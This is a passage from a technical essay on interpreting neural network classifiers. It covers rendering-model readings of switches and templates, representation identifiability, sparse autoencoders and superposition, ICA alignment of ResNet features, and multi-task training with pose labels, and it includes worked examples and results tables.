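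"Exact" applies only within a region, though, and the map leaves out the constant b_c. Balestriero and Baraniuk measured how much that matters by classifying CIFAR-10 test images with the full score and then with the template alone. One of their networks also used batch normalization, which rescales activations using their averages over the training images:

| Network trained with | Accuracy with full score | Accuracy with template alone |
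|---|---|---|
| No biases or batch normalization | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Biases and batch normalization | 80.6% | 34.6% |

On handwritten digits, the last kind of network dropped from 99.5 to 81.9 percent. The most accurate classifier is therefore the one whose templates explain its decisions least well. The constant also depends on the path, because a unit's bias reaches the class score only through switches that are on. Two paths can differ in ways that affect the decision but don't show up in the saliency map.

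The templates also differ from what a rendering model predicts. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that an idealised classifier, flexible enough to learn any template for each training image, will use the image itself. With ten classes, and the total size of the templates capped at 1, the template for the correct class is 0.95 times the image and the template for every other class is −0.11 times the image. In a rendering model, the template for a wrong class is the best available picture of that class, so given a photograph of a plane, the template for "ship" should look something like a ship.

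Real networks showed some of this behaviour. Some templates for a plane resembled the plane and others resembled its negative, although many looked incoherent. In the larger of two networks, the templates for correct and incorrect classes were closer to opposites. So a saliency map that looks like the photograph is weak evidence that the network has modelled how the photograph came about, since memorisation can produce a similar map.

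### Weights that need not describe an image

If "rendering" means only running the network's own filters in reverse, the gradient equals a rendered picture for any weights. Whether that picture is related to how images arise depends on the discriminative relaxation.

Generative training tries to make the training images and their labels probable together. For each image, the quantity it maximises has two parts:

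ln P(class, image) = ln P(class | image) + ln P(image)

To turn this into ordinary classifier training, Patel and colleagues first give the second term its own copy of the parameters, then drop that term because it no longer affects classification. Finally, they let the weights and biases vary freely instead of calculating them from the templates and the noise level. They compare this to separating the parameters of the world, which generates images, from those of the brain, which labels them.

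Dropping ln P(image) removes the only term that rewards templates for looking like images. To see the effect, take two classes with the templates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and subtract (0.7, 0.7) from both:

| | Class A | Class B | A's lead on the image (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04 |
| After subtraction | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.02 − (−0.02) = 0.04 |

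A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both rows give the same class probabilities for every image, and labelled data cannot distinguish the rows, however many labels there are. The first row contains pictures of the two objects, while the second shows only how they differ. The second row also has negative entries, so in a deeper model the upward pass might no longer find the best path.

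Patel and colleagues note that several generative models can have the same discriminative counterpart. So even if one rendering model fits a trained classifier's weights, others may fit them too, and the same switches could have a different meaning in those models.

They also explain that relaxing the generative model's constraints on the weights should improve classification when the model is wrong and labels are plentiful, but that the constraints help when the model is right or labels are scarce. The success of freely trained networks on large labelled datasets is therefore poor evidence for the rendering model, and may count against it.

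For an ordinary classifier, calling the path "the most probable explanation of the image" is an analogy. The network does compute the switches and shifts, and they do determine a linear formula, but nothing makes them probable causes of the image. The probabilistic reading is better justified for the DRMM and DGM when they train on reconstruction as well as labels, because reconstruction partly trains them to describe images. Even then, it depends on how well the model fits, which someone would have to check for each trained model.

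### One classifier, many possible paths

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves a broader result for a classifier made up of a network h that computes features and a final part c that turns them into predictions. The predictions determine a property of the features only if every permitted pair (h, c) that makes those predictions has the property.

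Most interesting properties fail this test. For example, if the lighting direction is added to the features but the final part doesn't use it, every prediction stays the same, yet features that had discarded the lighting now contain it. Invariance fails in the same way. Sevetlidis also trained models on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue, and found that different training constraints led to different features at similar accuracy.

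Switches fail the test even when the network has no unused parts. Suppose a score should equal x, where x is always positive. Either of these networks will do:

score = max(x, 0)

score = 1 + max(x − 1, 0) − max(1 − x, 0)

The first path has one switch, which is always on. The second has two switches, one on when x is above 1 and the other on when x is below 1. The score and its slope are the same on both sides of x = 1, so a person reading the second path might wrongly conclude that something important happens there.

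The gradient is 1 in both networks, except at the single point where the switches change, and it would be the same in any other network that computed the same score. If only the class probabilities are known, they still determine the gradient of the difference between two class scores. The path's template can therefore reveal something about the classifier's behaviour, whereas the individual switches may reveal only how one particular network implements it.

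### Reading 4,608 switches

The DGM layer with 128 feature maps of 6 by 6 needs only 128 templates, but each of its 4,608 locations has its own switch and shift. A typical entry in a list of these settings might be "map 37, row 2, column 4: on, shifted to the upper left". At five seconds per entry, reading the list for this layer alone would take more than six hours. If only a tenth of the switches were on, reading only their entries would take about 38 minutes.

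After examining the convolutional features, a reader would know which filters matched and where. To learn that the picture shows a truck facing left, they would have to work it out from hundreds of matches, which is the problem the network was meant to solve.

The most obvious way to shorten the list is to group it by feature map, which gives 128 groups of 36 locations and summaries such as "map 37 is active in the upper left". Such a summary is informative only if map 37 has a name. Researchers often look for a name by collecting the images that activate a unit most strongly. Zhao and Itti, for example, averaged the top 100 images for each unit. But a switch is on whether the activation is 0.01 or 10, so a name that fits the strongest 100 images may be wrong for most of the images that turn the switch on. One would have to check the name across the whole range of activations.

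Grouping entries by factor would be more useful. If the image-pair test from the previous section found 40 entries that reliably changed with the lighting and with nothing else, "lighting" would be a reasonable name for the group. Someone could test that name by changing those entries and redrawing the image, which should change the light but not the truck.

Paths may be easier to compare than to interpret, because comparing them does not require every entry to have a name. Patel and colleagues hoped to find the choice that went wrong when a network misclassifies a photograph. If the network classifies a nearly identical photograph correctly, one need only examine the entries where the two paths differ. Balestriero and Baraniuk developed a similar idea for whole images, using a distance that measures how much the codes for their regions differ.

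### Single units and directions

Feature maps are often hard to name because many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space.

Two units can hold three features if the directions are spread evenly around a circle:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
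|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Window | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network reads out a feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's row, adding the products and applying a ReLU. If only the wheel is present, the three readouts are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the wheel and fur are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These readouts identify the right features, but both values are too low. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. All three features change unit 1, so it can't sensibly be named after any one of them, although each feature has its own direction.

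A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It rewrites the activations as a sum of many learned directions, with a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients at zero:

loss = ‖activations − sum of fᵢ · dᵢ‖² + λ · sum of |fᵢ|

Here dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how strongly it is present, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Researchers use the method on both vision and language models.

A sparse autoencoder is close to a one-layer rendering model applied to activations instead of pixels. Its directions act as templates, and its penalty acts as a prior under which most switches are off. Patel and colleagues make a similar connection in their 2016 paper, where a variant of their model with continuous values at the top is closely related to spike-and-slab sparse coding, in which each coefficient is either exactly zero or drawn from a continuous range. Unlike the path, a sparse autoencoder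 keeps the strength of each match and isn't limited to the network's own units.

But sparsity doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder learns the features a person would choose. If red objects in the training images are always round, it can use one direction for "red" and another for "round", each with a coefficient of 1, or a single direction halfway between them with a coefficient of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 1.41λ for the second, so training tends to produce the merged feature. Correlated factors also cause problems for generative models with independent priors.

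Individual units separate factors in some networks but not in others. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained recurrent networks and transformers on synthetic data with two known factors. A linear decoder could recover the factors very well, but individual units in both kinds of network responded to both factors. Only about a tenth of the units in the recurrent networks were active at any time, so units can respond to both factors even in a sparse code. Zhao and Itti found that some units in a convolutional network were mostly sensitive to pose and others to the kind of object, and that training on pose labels made this division clearer.

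### Whether two networks learn the same features

There is little point in naming an ordinary network's features if they change completely each time it is retrained. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work tended to combine. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training leads to the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the factors that produced the data. A network that always learned "shape XOR position" would be statistically identifiable but have the wrong factors.

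They also allow for a margin of error, ε. Suppose two trained networks compute the same outputs, and the layers after the representation stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Their theorem then states that the two representations match, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within:

ε = constant × √(2L + L²)

The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the later layers distort distances more. The theorem covers intermediate layers of classifiers as well as autoencoders, and requires few assumptions about where the data come from.

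A rotation can still mix every feature with every other one. Nelson and colleagues remove it with linear independent component analysis (ICA). One of their tests used two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier. They measured the average mismatch between the two representations as a share of the representation's overall width:

| How they aligned the two networks | Mismatch |
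|---|---|
| Matching units one to one | 38.2% |
| ICA on each network, without comparing them | 31.2% |
| Best rotation, found by comparing them | 20.6% |
| Best linear map, found by comparing them | 17.5% |

ICA achieved 40 percent of the best rotation's improvement. Units match poorly from one run to the next, which is another reason not to name them. Directions match better, but a mismatch of a fifth is still large.

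To establish structural identifiability, the theory also assumes that the true factors are independent and not normally distributed, that the process turning them into images roughly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs the images perfectly. Nelson and colleagues tested this approach by training plain autoencoders on four datasets with known factors and then applying ICA. On average, ICA raised the score for how far each latent entry encodes only one factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised models. On the only dataset of real photographs, which show a robot arm, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44, while a specialised model reached 0.51. These are best-case results because labels were used to help choose the training settings.

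Their largest test used microscope images of cells. Biologists switch off a gene in some of the cells and look for an effect, but images from different plates also differ for technical reasons, such as which microscope took them. The researchers took features from OpenPhenom, a large model trained to fill in hidden parts of such images, and applied ICA without any labels. They then trained a classifier to tell altered cells from unaltered ones and tested it on plates it had not seen. The scores below give the chance that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one:

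| Gene | Original features | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

Whitening, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, accounts for much of the gain. ICA added between 0.004 and 0.025 for the six genes tested. The biological signal also became more concentrated. The most useful quarter of the original features predicted the alteration 16 percent better than the rest did, and this advantage rose to 33 percent after whitening and 39 percent after ICA.

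This is good evidence that an ordinary model's features contain biological and technical variation in partly separable directions, and that a procedure that needs little computation can find them. The separation is far from complete, and the evidence for it is indirect because the tests measured how well the biological signal transferred to new plates. OpenPhenom is also trained to reconstruct images rather than classify them, which favors preserving nuisance factors that a classifier could discard.

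The result doesn't carry over to the path, because each switch depends on the axis of a single unit. Suppose position p and lighting l range from −1 to 1, and consider two pictures with p = 0.5, one bright (l = 0.2) and one dim (l = −0.2). In a network with a unit for each factor, the lighting switch is on for the bright picture and off for the dim one. In a network whose units compute p + l and p − l, the values are 0.7 and 0.3 for the bright picture, and 0.3 and 0.7 for the dim one. Both switches are on for both pictures, so they don't distinguish the two, even though a rotation of the activations recovers the lighting perfectly.

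### What labels and extra tasks add

Patel and colleagues predicted that a network trained only to name objects would also learn about pose. The work of Vafidis and colleagues suggests a condition under which training on labels should have this effect. In their set-up, a network receives noisy measurements of D hidden factors, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function, and has to answer several yes-or-no questions at once. Each answer depends on which side of a straight boundary the factors lie.

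The proof relies on being able to calculate a distance from an accurate probability. Suppose the network's estimate of each of two factors has a standard error of 0.1. If it assigns an 84 percent probability to the first factor being above zero, its estimate of that factor must be about 0.1. If it assigns a 50 percent probability to the sum of the two factors being above zero, its estimate of the sum must be 0, so its estimate of the second factor is about −0.1. Two probabilities are therefore enough to locate both factors. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 100 percent, and the distances could not be calculated.

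Vafidis and colleagues prove that any network that answers at least D questions optimally must represent all D factors, provided the questions' boundaries point in enough different directions. With sigmoid-like outputs, the factors are also approximately linearly decodable. With many more questions than factors, and random boundaries, the directions for different factors become perpendicular. In experiments with two factors, a linear decoder trained on three quarters of the range of values explained 96 percent of the variance in the remaining quarter, compared with 97 percent when trained on the whole range.

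However, the theorem doesn't support the prediction about object names. Nuisance factors such as a toy's azimuth don't change the answer, so none of the boundaries depend on them, and no number of questions about what the toy is will constrain its azimuth. Something else, such as the architecture or the course of training, would have to explain why Patel and colleagues could decode pose from the middle layers of their classifier.

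Zhao and Itti tested directly what happens when a convolutional network has to answer questions about pose too. They used iLab-20M, a collection of about 22 million photographs of toy vehicles and other objects on a turntable. One network, based on the well-known AlexNet design, learned only to name ten kinds of object. Two others also learned to identify which of 88 poses the object was in. The researchers removed the extra pose layers before testing, so all three networks had the same structure when naming new objects:

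| Training | Accuracy at naming objects |
|---|---|
| Object labels only | 78.5% |
| Pose labels at the top layer | 83.7% |
| Pose labels at the top and all convolutional layers | 84.8% |

The units in each layer also divided more clearly into pose units and object units in the networks trained on pose. The difference that pose labels made suggests that learning to name objects had not taught the first network everything useful about pose. The benefit carried over to ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. With only five training images per class, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 7.7 percent of the time after initial training on object labels alone, and 9.3 percent after initial training on pose as well.
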